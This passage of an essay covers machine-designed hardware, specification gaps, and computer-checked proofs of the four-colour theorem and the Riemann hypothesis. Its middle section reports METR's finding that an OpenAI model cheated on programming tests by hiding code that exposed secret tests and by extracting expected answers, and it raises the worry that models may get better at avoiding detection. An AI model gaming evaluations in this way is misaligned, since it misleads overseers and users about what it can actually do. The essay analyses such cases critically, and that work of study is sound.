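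Other engineers can check the second half of his remark by measurement, but the first half may be too pessimistic. In *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements*, Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026) built a machine-designed filter and then investigated how it worked. The filter had to let low frequencies through and block high ones. Its layout was a grid of 13 × 13 squares, each either metal or bare, which allows about 7 × 10⁵⁰ layouts. The researchers simulated 100,000 random layouts, quadrupled the set by rotating and mirroring them, and trained a neural network to predict how any layout would behave. An evolutionary search then used the network's predictions to find a good one.

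The finished filter closely matched the simulation. It lost at most about 8% of the power at frequencies up to 7 GHz, and blocked more than 99% above 9.5 GHz. The researchers moved a tiny probe across it to map the electric field. At low frequencies, the signal followed a continuous path of metal squares, much as it would follow an ordinary transmission line. Near the cut-off, standing waves appeared that partly resembled those in one conventional type of filter. People could therefore work out a good deal about a design that none of them would have drawn, although a filter with 169 squares is simpler than a whole chip.

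In *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers*, Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to design part of an amplifier, then built and measured the amplifier. It turned 51–63% of its supply power into signal at full output, and 48–54% at a quarter of full output. These figures are good but not records. The paper's comparison includes a 2020 amplifier of a different type that reached 60–74% and 50–64% at higher frequencies, but the new amplifier spilled less power into neighbouring channels after software correction.

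### Designs that pass the test and fail the purpose

Thompson's circuit had a specification gap, because a tone detector is not much use if it works only near the temperature of one laboratory. Such a gap can also be visible in the stated conditions, before anyone builds anything. *Machine Learning Assisted Inverse Design of Pixelated mmWave Patch Antennas* (2026) describes four antennas produced by a search with one condition, that they reflect no more than a tenth of the power that reaches them. A resistor of the right value would meet this condition perfectly and transmit almost nothing. The search considered only antenna layouts, so it could not have returned a resistor, but it could have returned an antenna that wasted power as heat or sent it the wrong way. The researchers checked the designs in simulation, and plan to build them and to add direction, strength and efficiency to the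 targets.

Lehman and colleagues collected older cases in which a search exploited such a gap. In one, researchers used an evolutionary program to repair faulty sorting software, and their tests checked whether the output was in order. The search produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The researchers had assumed that anyone repairing a sorting program would make it return the numbers.

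Another search produced a set of lenses that was twice as good, by the stated measure, as the best designs from an earlier method. One of the lenses was more than 20 metres thick, which was allowed because nobody had thought to limit thickness.

In a third, more alarming case, Robert Feldt used evolutionary search in 1997 to design software for the cable brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected slow progress on such a hard problem and became suspicious when nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number did not fit in the simulator's memory and rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded a landing with no strain on the aircraft or pilot, although the force would have torn a real aircraft apart.

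Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions because they were striking, so the collection cannot show how often such failures happen. But they say the most common surprise in their field is probably that researchers select for something other than what they intended.

AI systems that write software now exploit gaps in much the same way. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this as the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts, not how long the model can run. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 programming tasks, the longest of which take people about a day.

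On some tasks the model scored well without doing the work. It hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR counts this as cheating, and detected it more often than in any other public model that it had run on the same software. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

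| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond METR's reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. An employer who wants working software should prefer the lowest, since a stolen answer is not the program they asked for. But the lowest figure may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids both mistakes in principle, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied mainly on the long-term trend and other test results from OpenAI to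 judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

Catching the cheating does not fully solve the problem. METR warns that it could become more concerned if later models seemed to misbehave much less, because the models might just be better at avoiding detection. Anyone who judges research by a substitute measure, such as a test score, has the same problem.

### Whether human designs have the same gap

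Defenders of machine design can reply that people also build things that meet the specification and fail. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened, in a wind of about 64 km/h. Its designers had allowed for the steady push of much stronger winds, but not for the twisting that destroyed it. People also exploit gaps in a specification deliberately. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Lehman and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which was originally about human institutions and says that a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to improve it.

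The reply is right that a specification gap is no reason to reject machine designs as a class, but it doesn't follow that the same tests are enough for machine and human designs.

One reason is that human engineers usually know things that nobody wrote down. Optical engineers would not propose a lens 20 metres thick, so a specification written for them can safely omit a thickness limit. This knowledge affects a search only if someone builds it into the score or the simulator. The engineers' advantage is a matter of degree, since the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge did not know about the twisting that destroyed it.

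A search also tries far more designs than a person can. Thompson's ran about 250,000 tests. If one design in 100,000 scores highly because of a flaw in the test, a person who tries 20 designs will almost certainly not find one, but a search that tries 250,000 probably will, and will then breed from it. The search is therefore like the solver in the earlier calculation whose wrong answers were unusually likely to pass the check.

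The remedy is to keep some checks out of the search. NASA's physical tests did this for the antenna, and testing Thompson's circuit in a hot room would have done the same. Such checks matter most for safety systems, where people may discover a missing condition only after an accident. They also lose some of their value with each use. If engineers keep rerunning the search until a design passes the final check, that check has become part of the score.

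Engineers can also use evolutionary search to find gaps. Feldt's landing software was useless on a carrier, but it exposed an error in the simulator that nobody had noticed. He later proposed using evolutionary search to test software and work out what its requirements should be. Lehman and colleagues credit this work with helping to start a new branch of software engineering.

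## The four-colour theorem and proofs too long for a person to check

Unlike an antenna's performance, a claim about every possible map cannot be established by testing, so mathematicians ask for a proof. They have usually expected a proof to be *surveyable*, meaning that a person can read it through and check it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved the four-colour theorem using a computer that checked far more cases than anyone could by hand.

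According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries have the same colour. Countries count as neighbours only if they share a stretch of border, not just a corner, and each country must be in one piece. Francis Guthrie suggested the idea in 1852 after colouring a map of the English counties.

### Kempe's proof and its mistake

Every correct proof so far builds on an incorrect one that the barrister Alfred Kempe published in 1879. Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with the fewest countries, so any map with fewer needs only four. He showed that every map has a country with five or fewer neighbours. He then tried to show that the smallest five-colour map could not contain such a country, which would mean that no five-colour map exists.

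Suppose the map has a country with four neighbours. Leave it blank and colour all the others, which takes only four colours. If the neighbours use three colours or fewer, one is left for the blank country. If they use all four, say red to the north, blue to the east, green to the south and yellow to the west, mark every country you can reach from the northern neighbour through red and green countries alone. If this chain does not reach the southern neighbour, swap red and green throughout the chain. The northern neighbour becomes green, and red is free for the blank country. If the chain does reach the southern neighbour, it cuts off east from west, so swapping blue and yellow in the chain that starts from the eastern neighbour frees blue.

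A country with five neighbours can require two swaps, and Kempe did not notice that one swap can break up the chain needed for the other. Percy Heawood found the mistake 11 years later.

### How Appel and Haken's proof works

Appel and Haken kept Kempe's strategy but examined larger groups of countries, called configurations. They needed an unavoidable set of configurations, meaning that every map they had to consider contains at least one of them. Each configuration also had to be reducible, meaning that it cannot occur in the smallest map that needs five colours. Together these properties imply that no map needs five colours.

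To find an unavoidable set they used a method called discharging. Give each country a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours, so that a country with five neighbours has a charge of 1 and a country with eight has −2. If exactly three countries meet at every corner, and the area outside the map counts as a country, the charges always add up to 12. This follows from Euler's formula:

countries − borders + corners = 2

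Each border has two ends and three borders meet at each corner, so there are two-thirds as many corners as borders. Substituting this into Euler's formula and multiplying by 6 gives 6 × countries − 2 × borders = 12. The left-hand side is the total charge, because each border gives two countries a neighbour.

The next step is to move charge between countries without changing the total. Appel and Haken give a simple example for maps in which every country has at least five neighbours. Each country with exactly five gives a fifth of a unit to every neighbour that has seven or more neighbours of its own. The total is still 12, so some country must end up with a positive charge:

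- A country with five neighbours gives away its whole charge unless it borders a country with five or six neighbours.
- A country with six neighbours starts at zero and receives nothing.
- A country with seven starts at −1. It becomes positive only if at least six of its neighbours have five neighbours each, and then two of those six must border each other.
- A country with eight starts at −2 and can receive at most 1.6. Countries with more neighbours fall even further short.

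Every such map therefore contains a country with five neighbours next to a country with five or six. These two pairs form an unavoidable set, but neither pair is reducible, so the example doesn't prove the theorem. Appel and Haken made about 500 changes to their own discharging rules before every configuration in the resulting set was reducible.

The computer checked that each configuration was reducible by going through every way of colouring the ring of countries around it. A configuration passes the basic test if every colouring of the ring either extends to the countries inside or can be turned into one that extends by swaps like Kempe's. Appel and Haken used a stronger method for some configurations that failed this test. The largest ring they needed had 14 countries, which can be coloured in 4,782,972 ways, or about 200,000 if it does not matter which colour is which. Adding one country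 to a ring roughly triples the number of colourings and quadruples the computing time.

The final set had 1,482 configurations, and the work took 1,200 hours on three computers. Appel and Haken also analysed some 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand. The journal's referees checked the hand analysis from the complete notes, but they checked the computer's part by running a separate program.

Computers also helped Appel and Haken discover the proof. They spent two years improving a program that carried out discharging, and it eventually began to produce strategies they could not predict, which were often cleverer than their own. They later discarded the program and did the discharging by hand, so a reader can check the proof without understanding how the program found its strategies.

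### Tymoczko's argument that the proof includes an experiment

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the proof changed what mathematics is. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, set out his argument roughly as follows:

1. A traditional proof is convincing, surveyable and formalisable. The last of these means that someone could in principle write it out as steps in a formal language.
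2. Appel and Haken's proof is convincing and formalisable, but it is not surveyable, because nobody could check the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
3. Mathematicians accept these calculations because they trust the computer and its program, and this trust rests on observation, like trust in a laboratory instrument.
4. The proof therefore includes an experiment.

Tymoczko concluded that the four-colour theorem was the first mathematical proposition that people knew *a posteriori*, or partly through observation. Philosophers had generally held that people know theorems *a priori*, without relying on observation. Tymoczko did not deny that people knew the theorem, but he thought mathematicians would have to change their concept of proof to include its proof, and accept that mathematics was open to the same sort of error as an experimental science.

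Secco and Pereira object that Tymoczko uses "surveyable" loosely. Sometimes he seems to mean that a person can take in the proof as a whole, and sometimes that a person can check every step. Appel and Haken's proof is surveyable in the first sense, since a patient reader can understand why checking 1,482 configurations is enough, even though the reader cannot do all the checking. This weakens the claim that the proof is a wholly new kind of thing, but Tymoczko's third premise requires only that the proof has steps nobody can check.

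### Teller, and Detlefsen and Luker

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. Teller argued that surveyability helps people find out whether they have a proof, but is not part of what makes something a proof. He compared the computer with a good mathematician whose proof he could not follow. Teller's failure to follow it would not make it a proof in a different sense of the word, and the same holds if nobody can follow a computer's proof. The possibility of a mistake is a reason to wonder whether the proof is correct, but it does not justify redefining proof.

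Teller seems right about what a proof is, but this answers only half of Tymoczko's argument. Even if the computer's calculations form a proof in the ordinary sense, mathematicians still need some reason to believe that the computer carried them out correctly, and Tymoczko claimed that this reason is empirical.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also writing in 1980, accepted that calculation has an empirical side but denied that this was new. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper relies on having copied the digits correctly and not lost their place. If this is enough to make a proof partly empirical, many proofs were partly empirical long before computers. Paulson (2023) points out in *When is a computer proof a proof?* that modern mathematics also requires people to trust tens of thousands of pages of other people's work.

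The history of the theorem supports them. A person could read all of Kempe's proof, yet mathematicians took 11 years to find the mistake. Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist who later worked on the theorem, notes in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* that people found several small errors in the part of Appel and Haken's proof done by hand. Appel recalled that the audience at an early talk on the proof split by age: people over 40 could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, and people under 40 could not believe that one with 700 pages of hand calculation was.

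But Detlefsen and Luker defend the use of the computer by conceding that much of mathematics rests partly on observation, which is close to what Tymoczko wanted to show. The philosopher Dag Prawitz is more careful. He agrees that people know the theorem only a posteriori, but thinks a computer's report of a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's.

The mathematician William Thurston (1994) thought the controversy over the proof arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the result. Checking 1,482 configurations shows that four colours are enough without giving a memorable reason. This is a fair complaint about the proof as an explanation, but it does not make the theorem any less certain.

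### Burge on computers and memory

The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that someone can gain a priori knowledge from a computer's output. He began with the example of memory. A mathematician halfway through a long proof may rely on a lemma, a smaller result, that she remembers proving that morning, without going through its proof again. If relying on memory counted as an experiment on her own brain, almost no long proof would give a priori knowledge. Burge thought that she may trust her memory unless she has a reason to doubt it, and that she infers her theorem from the reasoning she remembers, not from facts about how reliable her memory is.

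This depends on a distinction between justification and entitlement. *Cognition through Understanding*, the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on Burge's essays, explains that a person has a justification when she can give good reasons for a belief. Burge held that she can also be entitled to a belief without being able to give reasons for it. Malmgren (2006) describes how Burge applied this to testimony as well as memory. If the original thinker knew something a priori, someone who remembers it, or hears it from the thinker, can know it a priori too.

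Duede and Davey defend Burge's extension of the argument to computers in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. They think Tymoczko needs the premise that "carefully written computer programs reliably output true claims", which only observation could support. Burge's view does not need this premise. Appel and Haken's program carried out the same reasoning they would have done themselves, only faster, so they could infer the theorem from that reasoning. They would have lost their entitlement to infer the theorem if they had learned that the computer was faulty, but they did not first have to prove that it was working.

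Duede and Davey accept that people must test a program before relying on it. They say the tests show only that the machine can do the reasoning, and that the reasoning itself still justifies believing the theorem. This view is harder to accept for computers than for memory. People have little choice but to trust their memory, because they can't test it without relying on it. But a new program usually contains mistakes, so a mathematician who trusted one by default would often be wrong. In practice the dispute may matter less than it seems, because both sides think people know the theorem, and on either view a careful mathematician would want to test the program.

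### A simpler proof and a proof assistant

Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof in the 1990s. They followed the same general method but used a computer to search for better discharging rules, and reduced the set to 633 configurations. They also wrote programs to do the large case analysis that Appel and Haken had done by hand. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reports that mathematicians accepted this proof immediately.

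Gonthier was still not satisfied. In *Formal Proof* he points out that running the same program again is weak evidence that it is right, because the most common cause of "computer" error is a programmer's mistake, which the program will repeat every time. In 2000 he set out to prove that part of the 1990s code was correct. He succeeded, but then had to ask whether he had correctly stated what the code was supposed to do. He decided that the only way to close this possible specification gap was to formalise the whole proof, which he finished doing in 2005.

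He used Coq, a *proof assistant*, software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Harrison (2008) defines a formal proof as one written in a precise artificial language that allows only a fixed set of steps. One such step goes from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". A computer can check this step by comparing the symbols, whatever A and B mean.

A proof assistant has many parts that help people write proofs, for example by filling in routine steps, but only one part, the kernel, checks whether each step is allowed. If a bug in another part produces a bad step, a correct kernel will reject it, so people need not trust the other parts. *How to Trust A Mathematical Proof* explains that designers therefore keep the kernel as short and simple as possible. The kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, has fewer than 500 lines of code, which a person can check by hand.

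Writing out every step for every configuration would have been impractical, because some of the 633 involve about 20 million cases each. Gonthier instead wrote a program within Coq that tests whether a configuration is reducible, and proved that whenever it returns "true", the configuration is reducible. Coq then had only to run the program on each configuration. He compares this with 2 + 2 = 4, which people establish by calculating rather than by constructing an argument. The stored proof leaves out the calculations, so anyone checking it with different software has to run them again.

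Gonthier's proof has about 60,000 lines, but a reader needs to check only the couple of hundred that state the theorem and define terms such as "map", "adjacent" and "real number". Coq checks the rest. A reader still has to trust Coq, the software that translated it into machine code, the operating system and the processor. These are all general tools that people have tested on many other tasks. Gonthier says the way to confirm that the checking program works is to run it on many inputs, which is an empirical test. Tymoczko could therefore still argue that the proof depends partly on experiment, but the experiments no longer test a program written for one proof.

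The latest proof of the theorem lacks some of this protection. In *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) use more than 8,200 configurations to prove a stronger result, which also gives a much faster way to colour large maps. Their programs sort more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods into groups, and a computer with 256 cores can run all the checks in a couple of hours. The researchers have not formalised the proof, which they say would need a proof system with an accepted formal understanding of C++, the programming language they used, because slower languages could not handle so much computation.

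The researchers ask readers to check the published algorithms and code, then run the programs themselves. They also had Gemini, Google's AI system, check the proof, but warn that this does not guarantee the proof is correct. Gemini suggested a less cautious description of its own role, in which the software "flawlessly executes" the mathematics. The researchers' warning is more reliable, because rerunning the programs would not reveal a mistake that both they and Gemini had missed.

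### When nobody can follow the machine

Duede and Davey accept Burge's conclusion about Appel and Haken but deny that it applies directly to modern machine learning. They require the computation to be transparent to the people who rely on it, who must know what procedure the program follows and be able to see how the code carries it out. A trained neural network fails this condition because nobody can generally say what procedure turns its inputs into its outputs. Burge had considered a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody else can follow. A good track record would be a reason to believe the genius, but Duede and Davey do not think that such inductive evidence, drawn from past cases, amounts to mathematical knowledge.

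Duede and Davey imagine a neural network that learns to tell whether maps can be coloured with four colours and has never made a mistake. It then approves all 1,834 maps that, by their account, Appel and Haken had to check. The real program tested whether configurations were reducible, not just whether they could be coloured, but this doesn't affect the argument. They say the network gives strong inductive grounds for the theorem but no a priori knowledge of it.

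Suppose the network has been right on 10,000 test maps chosen at random. Its true error rate could still be about 0.03%, because a network with that rate would make no mistakes on the test 5% of the time. At that rate, the chance of at least one mistake in 1,834 new maps is about 42%, assuming mistakes are independent. The test record is therefore poor support for a theorem that fails if a single case is wrong, even though it would be excellent for most purposes.

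Duede and Davey's transparency condition may exclude more than they intend. Gonthier describes Appel and Haken's programs as opaque assembly language, which is code close to the machine's own instructions. Appel and Haken could follow it, but most mathematicians could not. If a computation has to be transparent to each person who relies on it, then most people who accepted the theorem in 1976 knew it only by trusting someone else, as they might know a result from the genius. Burge could reply that testimony passes on a priori knowledge, but then Duede and Davey would need to explain why it does so for Appel and Haken's readers but not for people who trust the genius.

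Duede and Davey think that a transparent proof checker can restore a priori knowledge. The opaque machine must produce an answer and a proof of it in a suitable formal language. A program that people understand then checks every step, and people can infer the theorem from what the checker has done. This works even if nobody can follow how the machine found the proof and the proof is too long to read. If the machine produces only an answer, they see no way to have more than inductive grounds for believing it. People are usually in the same position outside mathematics, for example when a model recommends a drug.

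This solution separates discovery from justification, and it is convincing as long as the checker is sound. But the checker has to meet a higher standard when a machine writes the proofs, because a search through millions of candidates could find a bug in the kernel, just as Feldt's search found the overflow in his landing simulator. A small kernel and a second, independently written checker both reduce this risk.

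People still have to read the definitions. If Gonthier had mistakenly defined "adjacent" so that no two countries were ever adjacent, Coq would have accepted a very short proof that four colours are enough.

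## The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 mathematicians received a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof was much like the one Duede and Davey had described. An AI system had found important parts of it, and it was far too long for anyone to read. But it was written in a formal language, so programs that people understand could check every step.

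### What the hypothesis claims

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. A formula called the logarithmic integral, li(*x*), estimates how many primes there are up to *x*. For a million it gives about 78,628, which is about 130 more than the true number, 78,498.

The Riemann hypothesis implies that this error always stays small. If it is true, then for every *x* from 2,657 upwards the error is less than

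√*x* × ln *x* / 8π

where ln *x* is the natural logarithm. For a million the limit is about 550. If the hypothesis is false, the error breaks the limit for some very large *x*, and by an ever larger factor.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function. For numbers greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, for well-understood reasons. It is also zero at infinitely many other points, and the hypothesis is that these all have a real part of exactly 1/2 and so lie on one line. Each of these zeros adds a wave to the error in the count of primes, and its real part determines how fast the wave grows. A zero with a real part of 0.6 would add a wave that grows roughly like *x*^0.6, which is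 100 times √*x* when *x* is 10²⁰.

Computers had already confirmed that the first 12 trillion or so zeros lie on the line. Mathematicians did not accept this as a proof, and they have good reason to be careful. The estimate li(*x*) for the number of primes up to *x* is too high for every *x* from 2 upwards at which anyone has counted the primes, yet John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low for infinitely many *x*.

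### What Alpöge released

Levent Alpöge is a mathematician at Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude. On 20 November 2026 he posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files. The code was written in Lean, a proof assistant like the one Gonthier used for the four-colour theorem. It proved the Riemann hypothesis and also the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), he worked on the proof from 6 October to 16 November with an internal version of Claude.

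The proof adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, where it amounts to a limit on how many solutions certain equations have. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero several times at each solution, as (*x* − 3)² is zero twice at 3. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if ten of them fall at each solution, there are at most ten solutions.

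Finding repeated zeros requires calculus, which does not work on whole numbers. Alpöge describes a substitute in the note, which Zvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The substitute is a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, and each link stands in for one repetition. Alpöge chose this general approach. Claude then suggested that a sum over the primes up to *X* needs a chain of √*X* links, or 1,000 links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge thinks Claude's suggestion is the step most likely to astonish other mathematicians.

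Alpöge was open about how much he did not understand. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports a footnote in which he said he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. His account of them came from a machine-written summary, and he warned that it "might make zero sense". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it.

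Many news reports repeated his remark that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. He said on 23 November that he had been joking, according to the news article *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The code really was long, but he admitted that much of it was unnecessary.

### What the checkers established

On 21 November the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, Lean's large shared mathematics library, certified the proof. Their statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026), goes through four criteria from a blog post published eight days before Alpöge's release.

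1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. Mathlib already contained one, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not some other one. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it.
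4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

The first and third criteria deal with the danger that Gonthier's proof illustrated, a correct proof of the wrong statement. Mathlib's version fits in one sentence: if ζ(*s*) is zero, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary value there and excludes 1 from the statement. Mathlib's statement also existed before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit.

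This danger is common enough that researchers now build tools to guard against it. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a study of 100 conjectures, points out that a Lean file can compile and still prove something weaker than intended, or start from a condition that nothing satisfies. For example, any theorem about all even primes greater than 2 would be true, because there are no such primes. The researchers had one AI model translate each Lean statement back into literal English and a second compare the result with the original. This is cheaper than paying experts to examine every statement, but less reliable, because both models might misread a statement in the same way.

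Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate replication at the University of Waterloo, which he ran with Claude Code. He started from the published archive and carried out four checks:

- All 175,187 files compiled.
- The five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because Lean lets an author add an axiom, or mark a step as unfinished, and carry on as if it had been proved.
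- Lean's kernel accepted every file when he replayed the proof through it.
- A second kernel, nanoda, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems depend on and found no errors.

Rubinstein published his scripts and a dated log of the problems he encountered, so that anyone can repeat the work. He used Claude to run the checks, but this did not defeat their purpose, because the kernels produced the result and other people got the same result without him.

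### The trust that remains

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* addresses the worry that one computer is checking another's work. Claude and Lean are both software, but Claude is statistical and often wrong, while Lean's kernel only applies fixed rules. Lean has had bugs, which a search for proofs might exploit, so it matters that separately written kernels also accepted the proof.

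Understanding AI, a newsletter, goes further and claims that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. This is nearly right, but the checkers could also share a mistake without having any bugs. If Lean's logic allowed someone to prove a falsehood, every program that applied the logic correctly would accept the false proof. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, address this with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Anyone who still doubts the result on these grounds has to doubt set theory, and with it most of modern mathematics.

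The Lean and Mathlib communities also guarded against deliberate deception. Lean files can run programs while they compile, so a malicious file could in principle interfere with the software that checks it. The communities therefore ran their checkers on an export that contains the steps of the proof but nothing that can run.

A critic still announced a potentially fatal flaw on the day of the release, and said three days later that the code did not prove the hypothesis. Accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers shared the claim. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof*, reports that the experts' verdict has held up, but spends much of the article on the critic's academic record, which cannot show that her objection is wrong. The comparison of the two statements is a much better answer, because it directly tests whether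 the code proves the hypothesis.

### Shorter proofs and human explanations

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in two shorter editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original. Rubinstein finished checking it the next day. All 794 of its files compiled, and six kernels accepted it after a five-hour run. He could not isolate the checking software from the rest of the system on his university's computers, but Andrew Sutherland of MIT did so and got the same result.

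At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, a person would need about 16 years to read the original and about four weeks to read the compact edition. The compact edition would be surveyable in the sense that someone could go through every line, though reading formal code line by line is a poor way to learn why a theorem is true.

Several people have therefore tried to write the argument out as ordinary mathematics. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Rubinstein explains the basic argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. A whole number divisible by 1,000 must be either zero or at least 1,000 in size, so limiting its size leaves few possible values.

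MeteoWeb describes a six-page note that Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, published on 2 December. Holtz takes a weighted sum over certain primes and samples it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. She proves that the Riemann hypothesis is true if an average of these samples stays below a stated limit, because a zero off the line would make the sum swing upwards far enough to exceed the limit. She does not prove that the average stays below the limit, which is the hardest part of the argument and remains in the Lean code.

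| Version | Length | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean proof | 17 million lines | Checked by several kernels |
| Sernau's compact edition | 76,000 lines | Checked by six kernels |
| Sernau's readable edition | 300,000 lines | Passed independent checks |
| Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages | Rests on 13 hypotheses not yet proved in ordinary mathematics |
| The rh-lean-roadmap project's account | 1,687 pages | No complete independent review by people |
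| Bartosz Naskręcki's account | 1,155 pages | No complete independent review by people |
| Holtz's note | 6 pages | Proves the last part of the argument only |

AI systems helped to write all of these, so the written accounts need checking as well. A mistake in one of them would not affect the theorem, which rests on the Lean code, but a reader could learn a faulty argument for a true result. The kernels would not catch the mistake, because they check only the code. The same applies to any paper published alongside a Lean proof, since the proof does not certify the paper's reasoning unless the two match.

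A formal proof can pass its checks and still be unfinished. On 29 November the organisation Axiom Math announced a proof that extends the method to a wider family of zeta functions. According to Root.cz, an independent check confirmed that the code compiles and that it relies on three extra axioms, which stand for theorems from published papers. Someone still has to confirm that the axioms match those theorems.

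### A proof written without AI

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had been working on the generalized hypothesis for almost 12 years. Vakil stressed that Masullo had not used AI. The draft aimed to cover a larger family of functions than Alpöge's proof and took a completely different approach.

Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that Masullo and his former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had planned to work on the text together before announcing anything. Conrad said they released it early because staying silent would have encouraged the belief that human creativity needs AI. Within about eight hours, readers had found and reported problems with the help of AI models. Vakil gave no details and took no position on whether the strategy was correct.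 On page 522, Masullo had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie.

According to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Conrad considered the proof credible and without major gaps. Masullo himself said that the draft was in no way fit for submission. Masullo's view fits the note on page 522 better, because a proof that is still missing its main theorems has a major gap.

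The draft may still contain a correct and very valuable method. For now, though, the code that nobody has read is much better evidence on whether the Riemann hypothesis is true than the draft, which a person wrote and specialists can follow.

### Navier–Stokes and the October manuscripts

The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes of $1 million each in 2000. Another concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations allow a smoothly flowing fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time.

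In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version of the problem in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted related results the same day, and the dispute over credit that followed doesn't affect whether the proofs are valid. The institute's official description of the problem accepts an answer with an outside force. But people may suspect that the force is responsible for the result, so they would learn more about fluids from an answer without one. Experts had stated the problem very carefully, but its specification still has this small gap.

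On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed the stronger result in a 79-page paper. In their argument, the fluid starts out calm and nothing pushes it. The Hindustan Times noted that the proof depends on a numerical certificate, a set of calculations that Alpöge and Buckmaster had yet to release. Unlike the Riemann proof, theirs was therefore published without some of the material needed to check it.

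OpenAI had published far more in October. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) presented 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, and warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Understanding AI gives a lower count of 706 significant results, and Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* gives 377, perhaps because some results took more than one manuscript.

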